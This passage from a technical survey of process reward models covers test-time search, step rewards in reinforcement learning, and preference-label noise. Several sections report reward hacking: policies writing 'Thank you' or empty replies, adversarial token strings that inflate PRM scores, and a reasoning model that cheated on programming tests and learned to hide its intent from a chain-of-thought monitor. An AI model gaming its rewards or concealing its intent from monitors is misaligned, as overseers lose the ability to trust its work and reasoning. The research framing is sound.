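| 5x = 3x − 14 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
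| 5x = 6x + 14 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

In round 1, the search follows 5x = 6x − 7 to x = 7, which scores 0.90 and raises that branch's average to 0.85. The extra visit shrinks that branch's second term and increases the sound branch's, so the search tries the sound step in round 2. The continuation x = 14 scores 0.95, which raises the sound branch's average from 0.55 to 0.75 and keeps it ahead in round 3.

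This recovery requires a policy that already assigns the sound step a high probability. If P were 0.1 for that step, its PUCT value in round 2 would be 0.66, and the search would visit other branches dozens of times before returning to it.

Snell and colleagues describe their lookahead search as MCTS without exploration. They argue that exploration mainly helps while value estimates are still being learned, and matters less at test time, when the PRM is already trained.

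### How difficulty and budget change the best method

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on MATH-500 using a small version of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes, probably because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. They then switched to a PRM trained on labels from PaLM 2 rollouts.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than both with the same budget.

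The average doesn't show how much the results differed between problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

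On easy problems, most samples are already right, so guiding the search with step scores helps little and mostly finds solutions that score well under the PRM without being better. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. On the hardest problems, the policy presumably almost never generates the step it needs, so even a perfect scorer would rarely be able to select it.

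Snell and colleagues chose the method and its settings according to difficulty, and roughly matched best-of-N with 64 solutions while generating only 16. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem they used to measure difficulty. They also tested a version that estimates difficulty from PRM scores instead of an answer key, but it used the same 2,048 samples. Achieving the fourfold saving therefore requires a way to recognise hard problems with much less compute.

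### Why more search can favour overrated steps

Suppose N candidate steps are equally good and the PRM's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score is then too high by about 1.5 standard deviations (0.15) for N = 10, 2.5 (0.25) for N = 100 and 3.2 (0.32) for N = 1,000, even though the PRM has no overall bias. A wrong branch with many continuations also has more chances to produce a score that is too high by chance than a sound branch with few.

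Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to derive a limit on the number of candidates. They assume one correct candidate, whose true quality is Δ higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones, and scoring errors with standard deviation σ. The best wrong score is then inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives

n_max = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

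The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates when Δ = σ, about 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

However, search with more than n_max candidates is still at least as accurate as no search. With Δ = σ and 16 candidates, far above the limit, the correct one gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random draw. If the share of correct candidates stays the same as the pool grows, and the scoring errors are independent and normal with equal variance, widening the pool never makes selection less accurate, because a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct.

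Accuracy falls only if the PRM gives its very highest scores disproportionately to wrong steps. Suppose 50% of candidates are sound, 49% are wrong and score below every sound one, and 1% are wrong but score above all the others. The chance of selecting a sound step from n candidates is then 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step selected | 50% | 90% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

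A PRM with this flaw would look excellent in a test with four candidates. Snell and colleagues saw a similar pattern on easy problems, and so did tests of the first GSM8K verifier with more than 400 solutions.

Dalal and colleagues also ran beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. One scorer was Math-Shepherd's PRM, and the other was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The perplexity search therefore favoured the most probable reasoning. With a beam width of 4, the search samples four continuations from each of four prefixes, giving 16 candidates per step.

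| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The same algorithm helped when the PRM scored the steps, but was useless or harmful with perplexity. The losses seem less certain than the gains, since the standard error for Llama with perplexity was 3.4 points at width 4. Accuracy with the PRM was highest at width 4, the widest beam tested, so the experiment doesn't show where PRM-guided search starts to fail. The baseline is a single sample, which takes far less computation than a beam of width 4.

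Dalal and colleagues' diagnostic takes little compute. They suggest looking at the gap between the two best scores, and comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small set of problems, before running a wider search. In high-school biology, the gap was less than 0.1 in 44% of the selections made by perplexity, so those choices were close to arbitrary. In one of these questions, the search dropped the right branch because a wrong one scored 0.009 better.

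### Search as a source of training data

The correct answers are known during training, so a search can collect good solutions for the policy to imitate, values for the PRM to learn, and the sibling preference pairs described earlier. Once trained on this data, both models can run a better search. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) repeats this cycle. In each round, MCTS looks for solutions to the training problems, the policy trains on those with correct answers, and the PRM trains on prefixes on or near a successful path.

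The PRM learns a value that combines correctness with progress. With labels taken from the tree, the value after step k is

v_k = max( v_(k−1) ± (1 − v_(k−1)) / (m_k + 1), 0 ),

with a plus sign if the step can still lead to the right answer in the tree and a minus sign if it cannot. The number m_k is the fewest steps still needed, and v starts at 0. In the six-step fraction solution, each sound step adds 1/6, so the value is 0.67 after step 4 and 0.83 after the sound step 5. The faulty step 5 leaves m at 2 and lowers the value to 0.56. That is still above the 0.50 of a sound prefix after step 3, so the values are safer for comparing siblings than for comparing prefixes of different lengths.

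The table shows accuracy on MATH over two rounds. The last column gives results for ReST-EM, which samples solutions without a search and trains on those with correct answers.

| Starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | ReST-EM, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMath) | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 25.9% |

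Only Llama improved in both rounds, and it had already scored 30.0% before training when its prompt contained worked examples. The other two models ended below their starting points. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues report continuous improvement, which is true of the average over MATH, a science benchmark and a Chinese exam set, where all three models improved in every round.

The evidence for the PRM is stronger. After the first round, search on MATH did not consistently beat majority voting at the same token budget. After further training, search reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for majority voting.

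Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, applied the idea on a much larger scale, again with small models for both the policy and the PRM. Every step contains an explanation and Python code, and running the code helps check the step. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they started from 747,000 problems and ran four rounds, which produced millions of solutions. Guan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview, and solved an average of 8 out of 15 problems on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The trained policy reached 90.0% while searching with a PRM at test time, so the 31-point gain doesn't show how much training improved the policy itself.

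DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes a similar loop that the company tried and abandoned. The first problem was the size of the tree, because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess position can. DeepSeek capped the number of expansions per node, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre solutions. The second problem was that a good value model, which guides every step of the search, was hard to train. As a result, the policy and the value model did not keep improving each other as they had in game-playing systems.

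DeepSeek gave no measurements for this attempt. It accepted that MCTS with an already trained value model can improve answers at test time, but objected to using it for repeated self-improvement on a large scale. rStar-Math is a counterexample for small models on problems with checkable answers, where running code provides a signal independent of the value model.

### Agreement across models

A PRM may also be unnecessary if several different models are available. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used the most common answer from four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) to choose among 12 candidate solutions written by Qwen3-235B. Each model solved the problem once, without seeing these solutions or the other models' work. Liu compared this method with trained reward models choosing from the same 12 solutions.

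| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting among the 12 | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| AceMath-72B (an ORM) | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Agreement of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

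On MATH-500, agreement beat all three PRMs by statistically significant margins, although it led the largest by only ten problems out of 500. Its leads over the ORM on MATH-500 and over the 72-billion-parameter PRM on GPQA are not statistically significant. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems.

The method works if the models make different mistakes, so that wrong answers scatter while right ones accumulate. Liu found that the correctness of repeated samples from one model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models from different families. Agreement fails completely when all M models give the same wrong answer. If p is a model's chance of solving a given problem and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer, this happens with probability

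s^M · E[(1 − p)^M],

where the average is over problems. For four models that are each 80% accurate, with s = 0.5, independent errors give 0.01%. In Liu's model of how difficulty varies, a correlation of 0.47 raises this to 0.4%. The measured rate was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

The panel's members are also much larger and newer than the PRMs and probably solve more of the problems, which gives the panel an advantage unrelated to how it combines answers. Liu partly controls for this by comparing panels of equal size and average accuracy. On AIME 2024, panels of distinct models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points. But when the members differ greatly in strength, voting does no better than the strongest member alone.

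The panel generates four full solutions per problem, while a step classifier only reads the candidates. Querying two models first, and the others only if those two disagree, reduces the average to 2.2 solutions per problem on MATH-500. Like majority voting, agreement works only if a program can match the answers or, when the answers are themselves programs, compare their outputs. It cannot identify a wrong step or guide an unfinished solution. On GPQA, majority voting's 33.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the ranking there might change if the models could reason at greater length.

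### Search with models that revise their own steps

Current reasoning models can try an approach, notice that it fails and start another within one chain. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) calls this internal scaling, as opposed to external scaling with samples and a reward model. This ability weakens the case for pruning, because a PRM that rejects incorrect steps can discard a chain in which the model would have corrected 5x = 6x − 7 two lines later and succeeded. The search needs a score that estimates the chance of recovery, which is closer to a rollout label than to a human label.

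*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from beam search on reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost accuracy sharply with more than two beams, while the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. The effect of a wider beam depends heavily on the scorer, so these results don't rule out a gain from a PRM designed for long, self-correcting chains.

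In work published in 2025 and 2026, PRM-guided search remains most useful for small models that write short solutions. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search is about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. The search is useful to someone who can't run the larger model, but it adds delay and computation to every answer.

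Tree search is also still used to build datasets. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) includes MCTS for collecting step labels, along with variants that restrict the search to more sensible steps. Full MCTS may be unnecessary, however. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which best-first search, which expands the most promising prefix found so far, did about as well when given enough computation.

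Zheng and colleagues also describe PRMs that filter the actions of web agents and find faulty steps in code for the model to repair. Repairing code this way does not require a search tree. Zhao and colleagues take the same approach to mathematics problems, with the policy using GenPRM's critiques to rewrite its solution, over several rounds if necessary.

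## Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the policy, whereas best-of-N and tree search leave it unchanged. The policy generates solutions to training problems, and each update makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. PRM errors do more damage in reinforcement learning because the policy can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates.

### From step scores to policy updates

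The PRM gives a reward r_t after each step t. The return adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …,

where the discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the return to expect at that point, gives an estimated advantage A_t. Each update then moves the policy in the direction

Σ A_t ∇ log π(step t | prefix),

which makes steps with a positive A_t more likely and steps with a negative one less likely.

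If only the final answer earns a reward, every step in the faulty chain gets the same return, and training usually discourages steps 1 to 4 as strongly as step 5. Step rewards can distinguish the earlier steps from the faulty one. Suppose the PRM scores the first four steps at 0.95 and the last two at 0.1, and a value model predicts a remaining return of 2.55 after step 3, 1.6 after step 4 and 0.1 after step 5. With γ = 1, a simple estimate of a step's advantage is its reward plus the value after it, minus the value before it. This gives 0.95 + 1.6 − 2.55 = 0 for step 4 and 0.1 + 0.1 − 1.6 = −1.4 for step 5.

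Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a value model alongside the policy. It also limits how far each update can go. If ρ is a step's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

With ε = 0.2, raising a good step's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no value model, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. It samples several solutions per problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four solutions is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58.

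### Math-Shepherd's training run

Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies using PPO, with a reward from their PRM at the end of each step. They compared the results against PPO with a single ORM reward at the end of the solution, and against fine-tuning on sampled solutions with correct answers.

| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
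|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.9% | 28.6% | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 79.0% | 29.9% | 68.5% | 19.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| PPO with PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 21.6% |

The PRM beat the ORM in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The standard errors are about a point on GSM8K and somewhat less on MATH, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single lead. But the ORM was a learned model, even though a program could have checked the answers directly. The run therefore doesn't show that step rewards beat such a check, which is the usual reward today.

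### How summed rewards go wrong

If the PRM scores every step at 0.9, five useful steps earn 4.5 and twenty harmless ones earn 18. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 3.7 and 7.9, so discounting narrows the gap but still favours padding. Using advantages as rewards avoids the problem, as shown earlier. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that summing also accumulates the PRM's errors, which lets the policy exploit steps that the PRM scores too highly.

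Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for much of the reward hacking in PRM-based training. Their method, PURE, gives each step credit according to the worst score in the chain. If step w has the lowest score, the return is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for steps up to w, and 0 for later steps.

To do this without changing the rest of the training code, they rescale the rewards before summing them:

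new r_t = r_t · exp(−r_t/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

When the temperature T is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on the worst step, and the sum becomes the minimum.

The next table gives the returns, before subtracting any baseline, for a nine-step solution from Cheng and colleagues' training. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the first error is at step 5. Cheng and colleagues show the returns for T = 1. The last column applies the same formula with T = 0.1, the value they used in training.

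| Step | PRM score | Summed return | PURE, T = 1 | PURE, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

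Summing makes the planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including the sound step 4. A policy trained this way can end up planning without solving the problem. PURE lowers the probability of all nine steps, as an answer check would for a wrong solution. With T = 1, the largest penalty falls on the first error, which Cheng and colleagues present as an advantage. With T = 0.1, the first five steps get the same penalty, which removes much of that precision.

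In PURE's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed rewards collapsed at step 25, even when answer checks supplied part of the reward. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Math-Shepherd also gave a reward after each reasoning step, but its training did not collapse. Wang and colleagues penalised departures from the reference policy 40 times as heavily as PURE did and capped sequences at 512 tokens, compared with PURE's 8,192. Both choices probably made reward hacking harder.

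### What PURE fixed and what remained

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K and then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. In the mixed version, the PRM scored every problem, and the policy also received answer checks on a tenth of them. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM, with checks on 10% |
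|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as answer checks, and policies trained with the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two rewards did best every time. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of the combination's 5-point average lead over answer checks come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Its lead on the other four benchmarks averages 0.6 points.

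The PRM-only results also depend on when training stops, because Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. With the PRM alone, reward hacking began at training step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. They saw reward hacking in every PRM-only run, so anyone using the method needs some problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

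They describe three forms of hacking:

- The policy plans and never solves the problem. Summed rewards cause this.
- It puts the whole solution into one enormous step. This came from a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.
- It writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

Using the minimum step score as the reward does not prevent short, irrelevant replies. An irrelevant reply that scores 0.9 beats a genuine solution whose weakest step scores 0.6. Although the minimum removes the reward for padding, it encourages the model to say very little. The PRM also scores each step without seeing what comes next, so it cannot detect that a harmless opening is the entire reply.

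Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but only if the PRM's rewards were not too large. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, a few long, repetitive solutions with correct answers appeared at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to the repetitive solutions they detected didn't help much, because the policy began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

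Gadetsky and colleagues saw similar reward hacking with both a supervised PRM and their unsupervised one. Training against the supervised PRM led to empty or nonsensical replies. With the unsupervised PRM, hacking began substantially later, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually began ending its replies after a single step.

### Plausible but invalid steps

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested what PRMs respond to by editing solutions from ProcessBench. The table gives the average change in score for two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

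| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored changes of wording, as they should. But the Qwen PRM scored solutions almost as highly without the question, so its scores must depend largely on whether the steps fit together. Unfounded assumptions barely changed the Skywork PRM's scores, although some of these assumptions may have been harmless. The row for unrelated questions is uncertain, because the paper's text describes the Skywork PRM as stricter than the Qwen PRM.

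Tiwari and colleagues then searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight wrong solutions. For a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, the best string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and raised the average for eight new wrong solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings consisted largely of formatting marks and words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack was much less effective against the larger Skywork PRM, where scores on the new solutions rose by only 0.06, and it failed against the Qwen PRM.

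A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can earn high PRM rewards without solving problems. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only PRM scores as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy earned the maximum reward from the Qwen PRM by responding to every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and its accuracy fell to zero. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

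Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics shows how much of the Skywork gain came from style. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but it is very unlikely to reflect better mathematics, because almost all the answers were wrong.

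AIME problems are far too hard for a policy this small, so its accuracy could have risen little under any reward. The experiment shows how easily a policy can exploit these PRMs when it cannot solve the problems. PURE's results suggest that a policy that can solve some of the problems improves for a while before it exploits the PRM.

### Training the PRM against an adversary

A PRM trained on a fixed dataset sees only the mistakes in that dataset. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a second model, the generator, to produce new ones. The generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution, and the PRM judges the result. The generator's reward is

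- +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it;
- 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it;
- −1 if the step is still correct.

The PRM gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B, and training alternates between them for five updates each. Half the steps the PRM trains on are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old kinds of error.

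The game needs a judge that neither side can influence. Juneja and colleagues use a program that measures how similar each step is to the reference solution and compares their numbers, names and order of operations. This avoids relying on another language model, but the program may mark an unusual but valid step as wrong and so train the PRM to reject it.

The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest PRM baseline when its new PRM guides a solver at test time. That figure seems too high, because one baseline's reported average, 72.6%, is well below what its five benchmark scores imply. Unweighted averages of the five scores give gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points across the four solvers. On MATH-500, the new PRM never beat the baseline.

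The adversarially trained PRM wasn't used as a reward in policy training, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown. The generator it was trained against only corrupts real solution steps, so the PRM may still give a high score to "Thank you". *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) also doesn't treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness. It builds a varied archive of attacks with verified changes in correctness and tests whether the PRM's overall score still goes up.

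### PRIME

Another way to limit hacking is to keep retraining the PRM on what the policy currently writes. With human or rollout labels, this would be too slow and expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid the cost with an implicit PRM, which learns from final answers alone. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of the same fine-tuned model: the policy, the PRM and a fixed reference. It then repeats five stages:

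1. The policy writes K solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The PRM gives each token y_t an implicit reward r_φ(y_t), calculated in the same way as the implicit step scores described earlier.
4. The PRM trains on the same solutions, with the answer checks as labels.
5. The policy trains on the token rewards and the answer checks together, using PPO's clipped objective.

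The advantage of token t in solution i is the sum of two parts:

A_t = Σ γ^(s−t) · [ r_φ(y_s) − average process reward of the other solutions ] + [ r_o(i) − average r_o of the other solutions ].

The first sum runs over all tokens s from t to the end, and r_o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of four solutions is right, the second part is 1 for that solution and −1/3 for each wrong one. The first part then raises or lowers this value for individual tokens within a solution.

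The updates limit reward hacking because the PRM learns from the policy's latest replies. If the policy starts writing "Thank you", the answer checks mark those replies as wrong and the next PRM update lowers their reward, whereas a fixed PRM would keep rewarding them.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRIME and, for comparison, with the same algorithm using only answer checks. After 240 training steps, average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without its token rewards. PRIME had already reached 36.8% at step 80, which fits their estimate that it is about 2.5 times as sample-efficient. It reached 43.9% after 592 steps.

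They also tried starting from a PRM they had already trained on other solutions. This worked less well than starting from the fine-tuned model, perhaps because the PRM had learned from text unlike the current policy's output.

A comparison with another team's work suggests a smaller advantage. On the five benchmarks in the PURE experiments, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains the same base model with only answer checks, averaged 48.0%. The two runs used different data and training settings, so neither comparison establishes the size of the effect.

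PRIME still needs an answer key for every problem. Its labels also count lucky chains as successes, and frequent updates don't correct that.

### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and people label them too slowly. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding search, but thought their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation.

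PRIME scores tokens, so it needs no step boundaries, and it reduces reward hacking by updating the PRM. PURE's mixed version also reduces reward hacking. Neither method can reliably determine whether a step is correct.

Outcome gating limits the damage from that weakness. Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 method for code generation, rewards good reasoning only when the program passes its tests. To see the effect in mathematics, suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus half the chain's average step score. As before, the PRM gives 0.95 to each sound step and 0.1 to steps 5 and 6 of the faulty and lucky chains.

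| Reply | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Lucky chain | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Faulty chain | 0.33 | 0 |
| "Thank you", scored at 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

If step rewards don't depend on the final answer, replying "Thank you" earns more than a real attempt with one mistake. Gating the rewards on a correct final answer prevents this, but the PRM then only distinguishes between correct solutions, where it can penalise those that reached the answer by luck. Problems the policy never solves give no signal, although step rewards were supposed to help most on those problems.

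Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, do the reverse and give partial credit only when the answer is wrong. They collect correct solutions to each problem and extract the intermediate results that these have in common, such as "5x = 6x − 14". A program then checks which of these results appear in the policy's solution. One version of the reward is

max( answer correct (1 or 0), share of intermediate results found ).

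A solution with three of the four expected results and a wrong answer earns 0.75. Yan and colleagues prefer fixed rules to learned PRMs because learned PRMs are expensive, generalise poorly and are prone to reward hacking. But a policy could still earn credit by stating an intermediate result without deriving it, and the reward requires correct solutions to begin with.

DeepSeek returned to rewarding the quality of reasoning in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so a verifier model reads the whole proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn its reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it listed did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and included this second model's judgment in the verifier's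 reward.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training the proof writer. As the writer improved, DeepSeek used repeated verification to label harder proofs and retrained the verifier on them. This resembles PRIME's updates, except that human experts provided the original scores because there was no answer key. The verifier isn't strictly a PRM because it gives one score per proof, though its critique has to locate the faulty steps.

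### Where step rewards remain in use

Published work on mathematics and programming now relies mainly on outcome checks. Yan and colleagues call outcome-based methods the dominant way to train reasoning models, and say they have low noise and strongly resist reward hacking. Yang and colleagues describe automatically checked rewards as the foundation of recent progress in both fields. Frontier developers disclose little about their reward mixtures, so they may still use step rewards in training.

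Step rewards are easier to justify where checks are unavailable or success is rare. An agent that navigates websites may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and a failure alone doesn't show which action was wrong. Besides the web-agent PRMs mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues list one for operating graphical interfaces (GUI-Shepherd) and others that score code line by line. Some agent tasks also allow intermediate checks that don't depend on a learned score, such as whether a command ran or a file changed.

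### Rewarding solutions and rewarding private reasoning

Step rewards can favour reasoning that people endorse, which Lightman and colleagues saw as a safety benefit. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a serious problem with this approach in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their reasoning model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its plan in its chain of thought, the private reasoning it writes before acting, so a second model reading that text could catch much of the cheating. But when the researchers penalised the cheating that this monitor detected, the model learned under strong training pressure to keep cheating while hiding its intent from its chain of thought.

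This result doesn't transfer directly to PRMs, because the monitor in the experiment was designed to detect bad intentions rather than mistakes. Still, any reward based on the text of the reasoning affects what the policy writes as well as what it does. Tiwari and colleagues' policy raised its score partly through its writing style, without being instructed to deceive.

OpenAI now reports in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during its own training. This keeps the reasoning more useful for monitoring, but it means giving up step rewards on that text.

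The dispute is partly about which text receives the reward. In most PRM experiments, the reasoning chain is the solution that the user reads, so rewarding correct, clear steps improves that solution directly. Current reasoning models often write a long private chain first and then a separate solution. A PRM can score the solution without seeing the private chain, much as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier judges the finished proof.

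That separation is probably incomplete, since the same model writes both texts and training on one may change the other. But it removes the direct incentive to make private reasoning look good. Scoring the private chain would also penalise false starts, which are often useful. The policy might then learn to leave them out of the text without changing how it reaches its answer.

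## Random errors in preference labels

Most methods for handling flipped preference labels assume that the flips are random, meaning that each pair's label is flipped with the same probability ε, independently of the others.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared people's choices with those of Google's PaLM 2-L, used as a judge. For each of 861 everyday tasks, such as seeing a film, PaLM 2-L wrote one plan and GPT-3.5 wrote another. People and the judge preferred the same plan 81.3% of the time. Agreement by chance would be about 50%, so Cohen's κ is 0.63. The judge chose its own plans no more often than people did (435 times, against 442). The paper puts typical agreement between people and models at 80% to 85%.

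A disagreement rate is not a flip rate. Two very different situations would both produce the 18.7% disagreement measured here:

- Every pair has a right answer, and the person and the judge each get it wrong about 10% of the time, independently.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but only 90% of people prefer the more popular plan in each pair, and the judge's choices vary in the same way.

Asking the same person to label a pair twice helps reveal careless mistakes, while asking many people to label it shows how opinion divides. What a disagreement means also depends on the question. If two people disagree about whether "5x = 6x − 7" follows from the previous line, one of them is wrong, but both may be right if they disagree about which of two valid steps is clearer.

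The Bradley-Terry model already allows for differences of opinion. If the true preference is 0.9, one label in ten will favour the less popular alternative even when no label is wrong. Changing those labels to match the majority would make the preference look unanimous. Label flips are errors on top of this variation.

### How flips shrink the fitted margin

If p is the true probability that people prefer a to b, the dataset will record a as the winner with probability

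q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

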